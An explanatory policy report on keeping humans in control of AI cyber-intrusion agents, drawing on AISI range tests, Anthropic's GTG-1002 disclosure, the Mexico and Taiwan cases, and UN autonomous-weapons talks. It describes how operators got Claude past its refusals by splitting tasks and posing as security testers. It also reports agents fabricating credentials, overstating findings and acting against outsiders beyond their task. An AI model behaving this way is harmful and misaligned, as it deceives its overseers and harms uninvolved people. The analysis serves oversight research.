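# Keeping humans in control of autonomous offensive cyber agents

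## What is an autonomous offensive cyber agent, and which decisions could a human keep?

An autonomous offensive cyber agent is an AI system that breaks into computer networks by planning and carrying out a series of actions, choosing each one based on the results of the last. Intruders have automated parts of their work for decades, but until recently a person had to read each tool's output and decide what to try next. That person's judgment set the pace of the operation and, in practice, many of its limits. AI agents can now do much of the reading and deciding. The espionage campaign that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in 2025 was an early case. By November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving software of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, according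 to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

Governments and the firms that build or use these systems therefore have to settle which decisions a person should still make. That is hard to discuss without knowing which decisions an intrusion involves and when each one arises.

### How an intrusion proceeds

An intrusion starts when somebody picks a target, which may be a ministry, a company or a single official's email account. During reconnaissance, the intruder gathers information about the target's systems and looks for one that might offer a way in. Entry usually gives them control of one machine, often of no interest in itself. The intruder makes sure they can keep that access, then moves from machine to machine inside the network, collecting passwords and wider permissions, until they reach the systems that matter. There they copy data out, change it or shut something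 down.

Specialists divide this sequence differently. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, has seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the victim's network. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, also has seven, from reconnaissance to the removal of data. Neither list has a stage for choosing the target or for doing damage, the two ends of the operation that outsiders have most reason to care about. The omission is reasonable for engineers, since the technical work lies between those two ends.

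The type of a cyber operation depends on what it does in its final stage. An espionage operation aims to collect information without anyone noticing. An effects operation aims to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data, systems or whatever those systems control, such as a pump or a payroll. The two look the same for most of their duration. An intruder with administrator rights over a database can copy it or delete it, so a defender who discovers the intrusion halfway through cannot tell from the access alone which kind it is. An espionage operation can also become an effects operation very late, with one further command.

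### What the agent does in the operator's place

A language model by itself answers a question and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model a memory, tools it can run, and rules for when to continue and when to stop. The agent then works in a loop, which Shahriar and colleagues divide into eight steps. It takes in the task, retrieves relevant information from memory, reasons about it, makes a plan, selects an action, executes it, observes the result, and reviews its own work before the next round. Simple agents skip some of these steps, and an agent may select, execute and observe dozens of times while following a single plan.

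In an intrusion, the agent uses this loop to do what a human operator used to do between commands. During reconnaissance, it reads through a long list of the target's systems and marks the few worth a closer look. Most attempts to break in fail, but each failure reveals something about the target system, which the agent uses to revise the next attempt. Once inside the network, it uses clues on each machine to decide where to go next. Finally, it picks out the handful of files that match its instructions from the thousands that don't. The agent repeats the loop at each stage, so the operator's part can shrink to writing the sentence that sets the goal. If that sentence is vague enough, such as "collect whatever is available on a country's shipbuilding industry", the agent also picks the targets.

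The scaffold matters as much as the model. Shahriar and colleagues found that many offensive agents get their power from the scaffold, because the underlying model often refuses the same task when asked directly.

Scripts and traditional worms can look like agents from the outside, but their authors decide in advance what they will do. A script runs the same list of commands every time and fails when it meets a system its author did not foresee. A worm is a program that copies itself to other machines without a human decision for each one, and some worms have spread much further than their authors intended. Someone who obtains a traditional worm's code can still work out, at least in principle, what it will do on each machine it reaches. Reading an agent's code isn't enough to predict what it will do to a given machine, because its next action depends on how its model interprets the last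 result. An agent can run on one server without spreading, but if it installs copies of itself on the machines it breaks into, it is also a worm.

### How far agents get without help

Some of the best public evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model that already has network access must carry out the rest of an attack by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

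AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is harder. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further GPT-6 Astra run lost to an infrastructure fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models were told only their objective, which was to gain administrator control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2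 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The models did not face an opponent. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team, and neither people nor software investigated alarms or removed the intruder. AISI's earlier ranges were easier still. AISI noted that they had neither defenders nor defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. A model can therefore succeed on a range with conspicuous actions that might end a real operation within the hour. Help Net Security also points out that Zero Energy's network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today, and that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. A configuration error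 also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though still without login credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who wrote that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

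In the same article, Haigh says the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI regards its figures as a minimum because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human adviser could improve them. Failures on a range are harder to interpret than successes. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains that AISI's earlier range tests cannot distinguish a model that lacks hacking skill from one that loses track of a long plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's lack of any success on Zero Energy could have either cause.

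These results cover only the middle of an intrusion. AISI chose the target, cut off internet access and defined success as gaining control, so no model had to decide whom to attack or whether to do damage. The results suggest that the best current agents can get through a moderately well-protected network without human involvement when no one is actively defending it. The sealed test range was not designed to measure whether they would stop where a person wanted them to.

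Attacks outside the laboratory look less impressive so far. Since September 2026, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", packages that connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the agency found the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had no capabilities beyond those of ordinary attackers. The attacks were, however, faster, more persistent and cheaper.

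### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Once an agent can run without a person, whoever sets it up decides whether a person takes part. Shahriar and colleagues describe four levels of autonomy. A Level 0 system only makes recommendations, and a Level 1 system assists a human operator. A Level 2 system executes parts of the work independently but waits for approval at critical decision points, and a Level 3 system plans and executes everything with little or no human intervention. The same model can be used in a Level 1 assistant or a Level 3 agent, and the only difference is whether a person approves actions before they happen.

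People who write about autonomous weapons use different terms, based on what a person can do and when. With a human in the loop, an action waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop individual actions.

Suppose an intelligence service orders an agent to copy the design files for one engine from a shipbuilder's network. The agent gets in and finds that the files are not there, but it discovers a connection to a maintenance contractor's network, which probably has them.

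If the officer in charge is in the loop, the agent stops, shows her the step it proposes and its reasons, and waits for her decision. She can refuse if, for example, she knows that the contractor also maintains hospital equipment. If she has gone home, the agent waits until she returns in the morning.

If she is on the loop, the agent enters the contractor's network at once and a line appears in a log on her screen. She can stop the agent only if she sees the line, understands it and reacts before the agent has finished, which may be difficult. Help Net Security describes intrusions that go from first foothold to data theft in minutes, too fast for defenders who rely on people alone. A supervisor on the attacking side has no more time than those defenders.

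If she is out of the loop, she gives the order on Monday and on Thursday reads the agent's report, which might not mention the contractor.

One operation can combine all of these arrangements. The service might require approval for every new organization, have someone watch each move to a new machine, and let the agent open files on its own. Asking whether there is a human in the loop is therefore useful only if the question specifies which action. The four-level scale has the same problem. Level 3 covers both an officer who is watching the log and one who is away, and Level 2 requires approval at critical points without defining which points are critical.

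### The decisions that reach other people

The strongest candidates for human control are decisions that affect people outside the operation. In a military or intelligence service, a person with authority approves a defined action beforehand. The scope of this authorization is the systems, actions and times it covers. Decisions about target selection, escalation and self-propagation either set that scope or exceed it.

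Target selection is the decision which organizations, networks or machines an operation may enter or affect. The order in the example mentioned neither the contractor nor the hospitals. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues in the same Help Net Security article that less valuable targets used to have some protection because skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable ones, whereas agents are cheap enough to search anyone's systems. If he is right, somebody now has to decide to limit the targets. Agents can also act against outsiders when their operators intend no harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that during one of AISI's own evaluations, agents with internet access took action against real people and systems outside their task.

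Escalation is a move to an action with graver consequences than those already approved, for example from collecting data to disrupting a system. ("Privilege escalation" is a separate security term for gaining wider permissions on a machine.) People who depend on a service may not notice an intruder copying its files, but they notice when the service stops. IBTimes UK reports that after a cyber attack in November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions lost some of its online services and had to promise not to penalize claimants who could not attend appointments or update their details as a result. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, although the investigation was still open. Escalation between states carries a further danger because a government that tolerates some spying may respond quite differently to sabotage.

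A program or agent self-propagates when it spreads to more machines without a human deciding on each one. An agent that moves from computer to computer inside the shipbuilder's offices is already doing this, though within an organization that somebody chose. If it spreads beyond the shipbuilder, the connections between networks determine who is affected, and they can lead to companies and countries outside the original order. The owners of those machines may never have heard of the shipbuilder. Copies that run independently also keep running when the operator switches off the original, so an order to stop may reach only part of the operation.

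A single step can involve all of this. Suppose the agent installs a copy of itself on the contractor's network, and the copy disables a monitoring system to stay hidden. Within perhaps a minute, the agent has picked a new target, spread to it and moved from collecting to disrupting. An officer who had asked to approve only "new targets" would need to have decided beforehand whether a contractor with a direct connection to the shipbuilder counts as one.

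## What did humans decide in the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025?

The human operators chose the organizations to attack and approved the break-ins, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data. An AI agent did most of the work between these decisions. This account comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and no outsider has been able to check much of it.

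Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning the accounts involved, and published its findings on November 13. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002, and expresses "high confidence" in this attribution in a shorter summary published under the same title. The group attacked roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The summary originally gave the agent's peak speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still faster than a person could manage.

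The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside its own framework. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude, so that each looked like ordinary security work. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defenses. The agent therefore made thousands of small choices without being told their real purpose.

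### Who decided what in each phase

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, an operator entered a target, and the AI had almost no part in the choice. Anthropic's account starts there, so it doesn't cover who drew up the list of targets or whether an official had approved it.

In the second phase, the agent carried out reconnaissance against several targets at once with hardly any guidance. It catalogued hundreds of services and, in one network the group had broken into, picked out the databases and other systems that looked most valuable. Anthropic mentions no human approval during this phase. The agent's selections still shaped what came later, because the operators based their decisions on its findings.

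In the third phase, the agent looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and compiled a report for an operator, who decided whether to go ahead. In a typical sequence described by Anthropic, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The agent had already tested its code on the target before the operator saw the report. The operator therefore made the decision after the agent had begun attacking but before it gained a foothold in the network.

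In the fourth phase, the agent collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on one system after another to find out what each one gave access to. Anthropic's overview states that operators authorized the use of stolen credentials to move through the network, but its description of the phase states that they reviewed the credentials and authorized access only to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second description is accurate, the agent could spread through much of a victim's network without a human decision for each machine. Anthropic also does not explain who judged whether a system was sensitive. If the agent did, it also decided when to ask for human authorization.

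The agent had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. In Anthropic's example, it logged in to a database, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. This took two to six hours. An operator then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. If the example follows the order of events, the agent had created the hidden account and downloaded the data before anyone approved anything in this phase, so the operator was mostly deciding what the group would keep.

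In the last phase, the agent wrote up the operation so that another operator could continue it. Anthropic has evidence that the group then handed its access to other teams. Anthropic reports no disruption, but any decision to move from spying to disruption would have come after the events it describes.

### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic estimates that the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" independently and that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of total effort. It bases this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but gives no formula. Anthropic's summary gives the same 80 to 90 percent as a share "of the campaign", which is a larger claim because a campaign also includes choosing targets.

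Either way, the figure measures how much of the work the agent did, which is a poor guide to who was in charge. Suppose an operator allows an agent to try 900 stolen passwords. The operator has made one decision, and the agent has performed 900 actions, more than 99 percent of the total. If the agent tries 9,000 passwords instead, its share rises, but the operator has handed over no further decisions and could still have prevented every attempt by refusing at the start.

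The operator's share of the combined working time was also small in Anthropic's two timed examples, between about 1 and 14 percent depending on which ends of the ranges one takes. In that time, the operator decided whether the agent would enter a network and which data the group would keep.

The often-repeated figure of four to six human decisions appears only in Anthropic's summary, as "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", without a list. The full report gives no number, but it does name the decisions:

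- which organization to attack
- whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation
- whether to use stolen credentials to move through the network
- whether to enter particularly sensitive systems
- which data to take and keep

That makes five, or four if the approvals for credentials and sensitive systems were the same one, so the summary's estimate is plausible. "Campaign" here probably means the operation against one target, because in the full report operators start a campaign by entering a target, and the agent runs several campaigns in parallel. Thirty complete campaigns would then have needed 120 to 180 human decisions. The real number was probably much lower, since most of the intrusions failed and would not have reached the later approvals.

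Humans may also have done more than Anthropic could tell. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude. If the operators debated a target or tested a password by hand, that work would not appear in its records.

### The agent's false claims

Some of that unseen work was probably checking Claude's results. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The group had to validate every result Claude claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Irregular, a security firm that runs attack simulations with AI developers, makes the same point in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* and adds that the checking slowed the campaign.

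This is hard to reconcile with approvals that took as little as two minutes. The operators may have checked the agent's work elsewhere or at another time, or they may have approved some steps based on reports they had not verified. SC Media also questioned how the claimed autonomy fits with the need for human validation. Whether the operators verified the reports matters to anyone who wants to copy these approvals, because a person who sees only the agent's own report may be approving a step based on something the agent invented. The risk grows when the agent works faster than the person can read.

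### What security researchers doubted

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that let other organizations check whether the same intruder has breached their systems. According to CyberScoop, he also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Some critics called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

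In response, Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organizations with which it has sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but shared some of the concern about transparency. Keeping the indicators private is reasonable because attackers could also use published ones to learn what to change, but it does not help outsiders check the autonomy estimate. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained its attribution to China either, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it at the time.

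Other researchers doubted that the AI had acted so autonomously. An Ars Technica article preserved in the AI Incident Database reports that they accepted AI could speed up particular tasks, but not that it could complete a long chain of them with so little human help. Many compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been useful for decades without making attacks much more severe. The low success rate added to their doubts: if the "handful" of successful intrusions means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17 percent of its targets.

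This doubt is now weaker as a general claim about models, because the AISI tests described earlier show that models released in 2026 can complete such chains on networks that nobody is actively defending. But the tests don't show what an older model did in September 2025, and the skeptics may still be right about that.

The dispute over the agent's autonomy does little to weaken the evidence that people made decisions in the campaign. If Anthropic exaggerated that autonomy, people made more of the decisions than it reported. Anthropic also had little reason to invent the human approvals it lists, because they are the part of its account that least supports a headline about AI-run attacks.

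### Mexico and Taiwan

A hacker began breaking into Mexican government agencies with Claude's help in the month after Anthropic published its report. The Israeli startup Gambit Security said the intruder stole 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter information, according to an early account of its findings in Claims Journal (2026). Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims.

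This operator was much more directly involved. Researchers recovered a record of 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands executed by the AI, or about one human instruction for every five commands, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). The security firm Trend Micro found the intruder's conversations with the agent on a server the intruder had failed to secure. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* concludes that the operator "didn't fully delegate" the intrusions, used the agent mainly as an assistant, and interrupted and corrected it when it went in an unwanted direction.

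The AI still influenced the choice of targets. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes Gambit's Curtis Simpson as saying that it produced thousands of reports telling the operator "exactly which internal targets to attack next". An operator who accepts most of these suggestions makes each decision, but the AI has done much of the choosing. The prompt count cannot show how often the operator accepted them.

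The Taiwanese case is more disputed. In August 2026, Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, described an attack on an unnamed Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream had recovered the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Up to eight agents at a time reportedly mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records in 12 waves over roughly four days in early July. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) relays the Financial Times's account that the system changed tactics by itself whenever it got stuck. Dream said the attack then moved on to the government's IT suppliers, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. It is unclear from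 the published accounts whether a person ordered this expansion to new organizations.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on August 13 that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026). The ministry described a mixture of manual operations and AI agents (Channel NewsAsia, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*), which is hard to reconcile with the label "fully autonomous". Cris Thomas, of the code security company Semgrep, told Channel NewsAsia that a person still had to choose the targets and set the objective.

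Of the three accounts, the Mexican one has the best evidence about human involvement, because two firms studied the intruder's own records and reached compatible conclusions. Some details still differ between reports. Gambit counted nine agencies in its April report, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026), while Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* had earlier given ten and a financial institution. Taiwan's government has confirmed the attack there, but Dream declined to share the data behind its claims about autonomy. The GTG-1002 account relies solely on Anthropic's reading of its own records. All of these companies sell AI or security products and benefit from public interest in AI attacks.

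### Why the attackers kept the approvals

GTG-1002's operators probably kept human approval steps because they were useful. An agent that invents passwords needs checking, a clumsy break-in can expose the whole operation, and someone has to decide which stolen files are worth analyzing.

These human decisions did not protect the victims, because the people approving the targets were the attackers. An operator who rejected an exploit most likely thought it would fail, and Anthropic describes no approval at which anyone had to consider who else depended on the system. The campaign had a human in the loop for target selection and for the move to exploitation, but for the victims it was still an unlawful intrusion into their networks. In the debate on autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" requires more than a person's approval.

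The approvals show that an agent can wait for a person without making an operation useless. The agent in this campaign sometimes sent several requests a second, yet it stopped at a few points for decisions that took an operator only minutes. An intelligence service could use the same pauses to ask whether a target is lawful or whether a hospital shares its network. The delay would matter little in an espionage operation that lasts for days, although it might matter more in an urgent one.

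Attackers who don't ask such questions will need the pauses for approval less as agents become more reliable. Once an agent's reports are accurate enough to act on without checking, a group like GTG-1002 can drop every approval after choosing the target, and perhaps let the agent suggest targets too.

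## What does meaningful human control require of a weapon, and what carries over to an intrusion?

Meaningful human control means that people can roughly foresee what a weapon will do, limit where and for how long it operates, stop it, and be held responsible for the result. Responsibility carries over to an intrusion almost unchanged. Foresight, limits and the ability to stop the agent need adapting, because an intruder usually learns what a network contains only by breaking into it, and because the effects of an agent's actions can continue after it has stopped.

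### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it urged the British government to require such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" excluded a person who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it, because that person has some control, but too little for a decision to kill.

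The campaigners worried about how these weapons pick targets. An autonomous weapon typically works from a "target profile", a general description such as the shape and heat of a tank, and attacks whatever matches. The user therefore doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack (Article 36, 2024). An operator who tells a cyber agent to collect whatever is available on a country's shipbuilding industry is in much the same position.

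Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Much of their discussion has concerned meaningful human control, according to Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, but they have never agreed on what the term means.

### What the main accounts require

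The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system's behavior to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognize their own moral responsibility for its effects.

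Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. If the agent in the shipbuilder's network stays out of the contractor's systems because hospital equipment depends on them, it is tracking the officer's reasons even while she is asleep. If it asks for her approval to enter those systems but describes them as "additional storage", she is in the loop but the tracking condition still fails, because her decision is based on a misleading description. Tracing can also fail if the engineer who built the agent has never heard of the shipbuilder and the officer who chose the shipbuilder as a target doesn't know how the agent picks its next step.

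Tracking is hard to prove. An agent may avoid the contractor for a good reason or because a login failed, and the result looks the same from outside.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, prefers limits that a commander can put in an order. It has long urged states to restrict the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack and the duration, area and scale of its use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also calls for banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, because other objects can change status too quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

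The US government has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, to "meaningful human control". A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding whether a weapon suits the situation, whereas "control" suggests some influence over the weapon after launch. The difference may be smaller in practice. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control to targeting, though in a disjointed way, and should adopt it as its standard.

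Diplomats combined the two vocabularies into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a working paper for the CCW (2025), a group of states noted growing convergence around this phrase. The phrase doesn't specify when people must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks asked states whether people could, in some situations, exercise it indirectly, before the system selects a target. If so, an officer who sets the system's limits on Monday and reads the report on Thursday might have exercised enough control, depending on how good her limits were.

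### Where the UN talks stand

The CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the "GGE on LAWS") spent three years on a draft known as the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, shows how specific the requirement had become. States should ensure that:

- a human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
- the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, with limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
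- the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention
- someone can deactivate it in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself
- it operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects

While the draft gained this detail, the rule behind it weakened. A November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of systems that operate without context-appropriate control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 version called such control "needed" but dropped the explicit ban. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) criticized that omission. Human Rights Watch also objected to the removal of a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. Similar language returned in the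 July 2026 draft, and the ICRC listed it among the provisions worth keeping, but the ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature was gone.

The group adopted its final text by consensus on September 4, 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems. He explained that some states would not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken existing obligations (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript of the session). At a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes (UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, meeting transcript).

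It is doubtful how much the agreed text binds anyone. According to a transcript published by the UN, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing law. Türkiye added that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to start negotiations based on the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups. Before the treaty's review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that they failed to win consensus. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according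 to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Whether the talks cover cyber agents

The December draft doesn't mention cyber operations. The UN disarmament office's page for the 2026 sessions describes air, land and sea scenarios that a UN research institute prepared for the delegates (UNODA, 2026). The UN's separate talks on information security have acknowledged that the two subjects overlap, but for years neither forum examined the overlap in any depth.

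Some of the wording would nevertheless fit a cyber agent. The draft covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair added "functionally" in the December version. Article 36 (2025) had warned that "an integrated combination" could suggest a single physical unit, although a system's functions may be dispersed. A cyber agent's functions are dispersed if its model runs in one country and its tools run in another. The draft also includes systems that damage objects without killing anyone.

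The treaty is about conventional weapons, so for it to apply, states would have to accept that software can be one. Even a generous reading would cover effects operations but not espionage, because an agent that only copies files doesn't "engage" a target in the ordinary military sense.

Another problem is that the final definition, as the chair explained it in the UN transcript, depends on what a system is capable of, and the group did not adopt proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A test of capability makes sense for missiles, since few people own one for any use other than as a weapon. Applied to software, it could include the ordinary programming agent that GTG-1002 used for its intrusions, along with every other copy of that agent. A rule for cyber agents would have to depend on how someone configures and uses them.

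### Knowing the target and its surroundings

A commander planning a missile strike can study photographs of the site. An intruder may know the target's name, its public websites and a few of its suppliers, but learns the layout of the internal network only during the operation. A rule that people must know the target's surroundings before they start would therefore prohibit almost every intrusion, even careful ones.

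A more workable rule would require the officer to know different things at different stages. Before the agent enters a network, she can find out who owns it and what the owner does. Before the agent disrupts a system, she needs to know what else depends on that system. She therefore could not approve the disruption in advance, when nobody yet knows what the system is connected to.

Most of the later knowledge comes from the agent, which can be wrong. Claude told GTG-1002 it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and an agent could as easily report wrongly that a server has no other users. The officer would need evidence beyond the agent's summary, such as the raw output of its tools or a separate check of who uses the server.

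Shared servers make mistakes of this kind likely. One machine in a data center may run systems for dozens of unrelated customers. If the agent deletes files in the target's account, the other customers probably notice nothing. If it overloads the machine or damages the software that runs all the accounts, they lose their service too. The officer therefore needs to know how the agent will attack as well as which target it will attack.

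The ICRC's preference for targets that are military objectives by nature doesn't transfer well to cyber operations. A warship is always military, but most computers that armed forces use are ordinary machines with ordinary software, and they matter to an enemy only because of their current use. Applied literally, the restriction would leave an autonomous agent very little it could disrupt. The reasoning behind it transfers much better, because a computer's use can change just as the bus's can. A cloud provider can take an internet address from a defense contractor in March and give it to a dentist in April, so an agent with an old target list could attack the dentist.

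The weapons talks also deal with how precisely someone must name a target. In the UN transcript, the chair distinguishes between a particular group of targets that the personnel have identified themselves and a category within which the system decides what to attack. Three named shipyards would be such a group, and "the shipbuilding industry" would be a category.

### Limits in space and time

A weapon's perimeter is an area on a map, and if that limit fails, fuel still limits how far the weapon can go. Software doesn't run out of fuel, and it can reach a distant machine as easily as a nearby one. A geographic border is also a poor limit for software, because a shipbuilder may store its designs abroad and two machines in the same rack may belong to different companies.

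A list of permitted networks, accounts and machines serves the purpose of the box better. The operator can enforce it with a filter that blocks the agent's connections to everything else, so compliance doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions. But a filter on the operator's server controls only the first connection. Once the agent controls a computer inside the shipbuilder's network, it can use that computer to reach the contractor, while the operator's server still connects only to the shipbuilder. The limit has to cover what the agent does from the machines it has taken over, where the operator is much less able to enforce it.

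Limits on where an agent goes also don't determine where its effects are felt. An agent may stay inside one company's payment system while shops in another country become unable to take cards. An agent may also spread widely but do damage in only a few places. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, spread to many computers outside its target, but its physical damage was much better contained because it was built to do damage only where it found a particular type of industrial controller. The rolling text refers both to controlling a system's effects and to keeping it within a perimeter, and an operation against a network needs both.

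A missile's attack ends with its flight, but after an operator stops an agent, the hidden accounts it created may still be there, as one was in Anthropic's example, and another intruder may find them. An order that ends on Friday should therefore also state what the agent must remove by then. In a long operation, the approval can also become outdated, because the officer may have checked in spring who used a server that the agent doesn't reach until autumn.

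The limit on the number of engagements is the hardest to apply to an intrusion. An agent that tries 900 passwords on one machine could count as making 900 engagements or one. The number of organizations or machines affected is a better measure, because that is what people outside the operation care about.

### Being able to intervene

In one respect an intrusion is easier to control than a missile, which a commander often cannot recall after launch. An intrusion consists of many steps, and an agent can wait for a person between them, as GTG-1002's agent did. The person may still not be able to make good use of that time.

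An order to stop may not reach every copy of an agent, and it cannot reach one on a network with no internet connection. In such cases, self-deactivation, which the rolling text offers as an alternative, is more useful than a stop button. A copy could delete itself after a fixed time unless it receives renewed permission, so that losing contact ends the operation. The operator would have to accept losing some operations to a bad connection.

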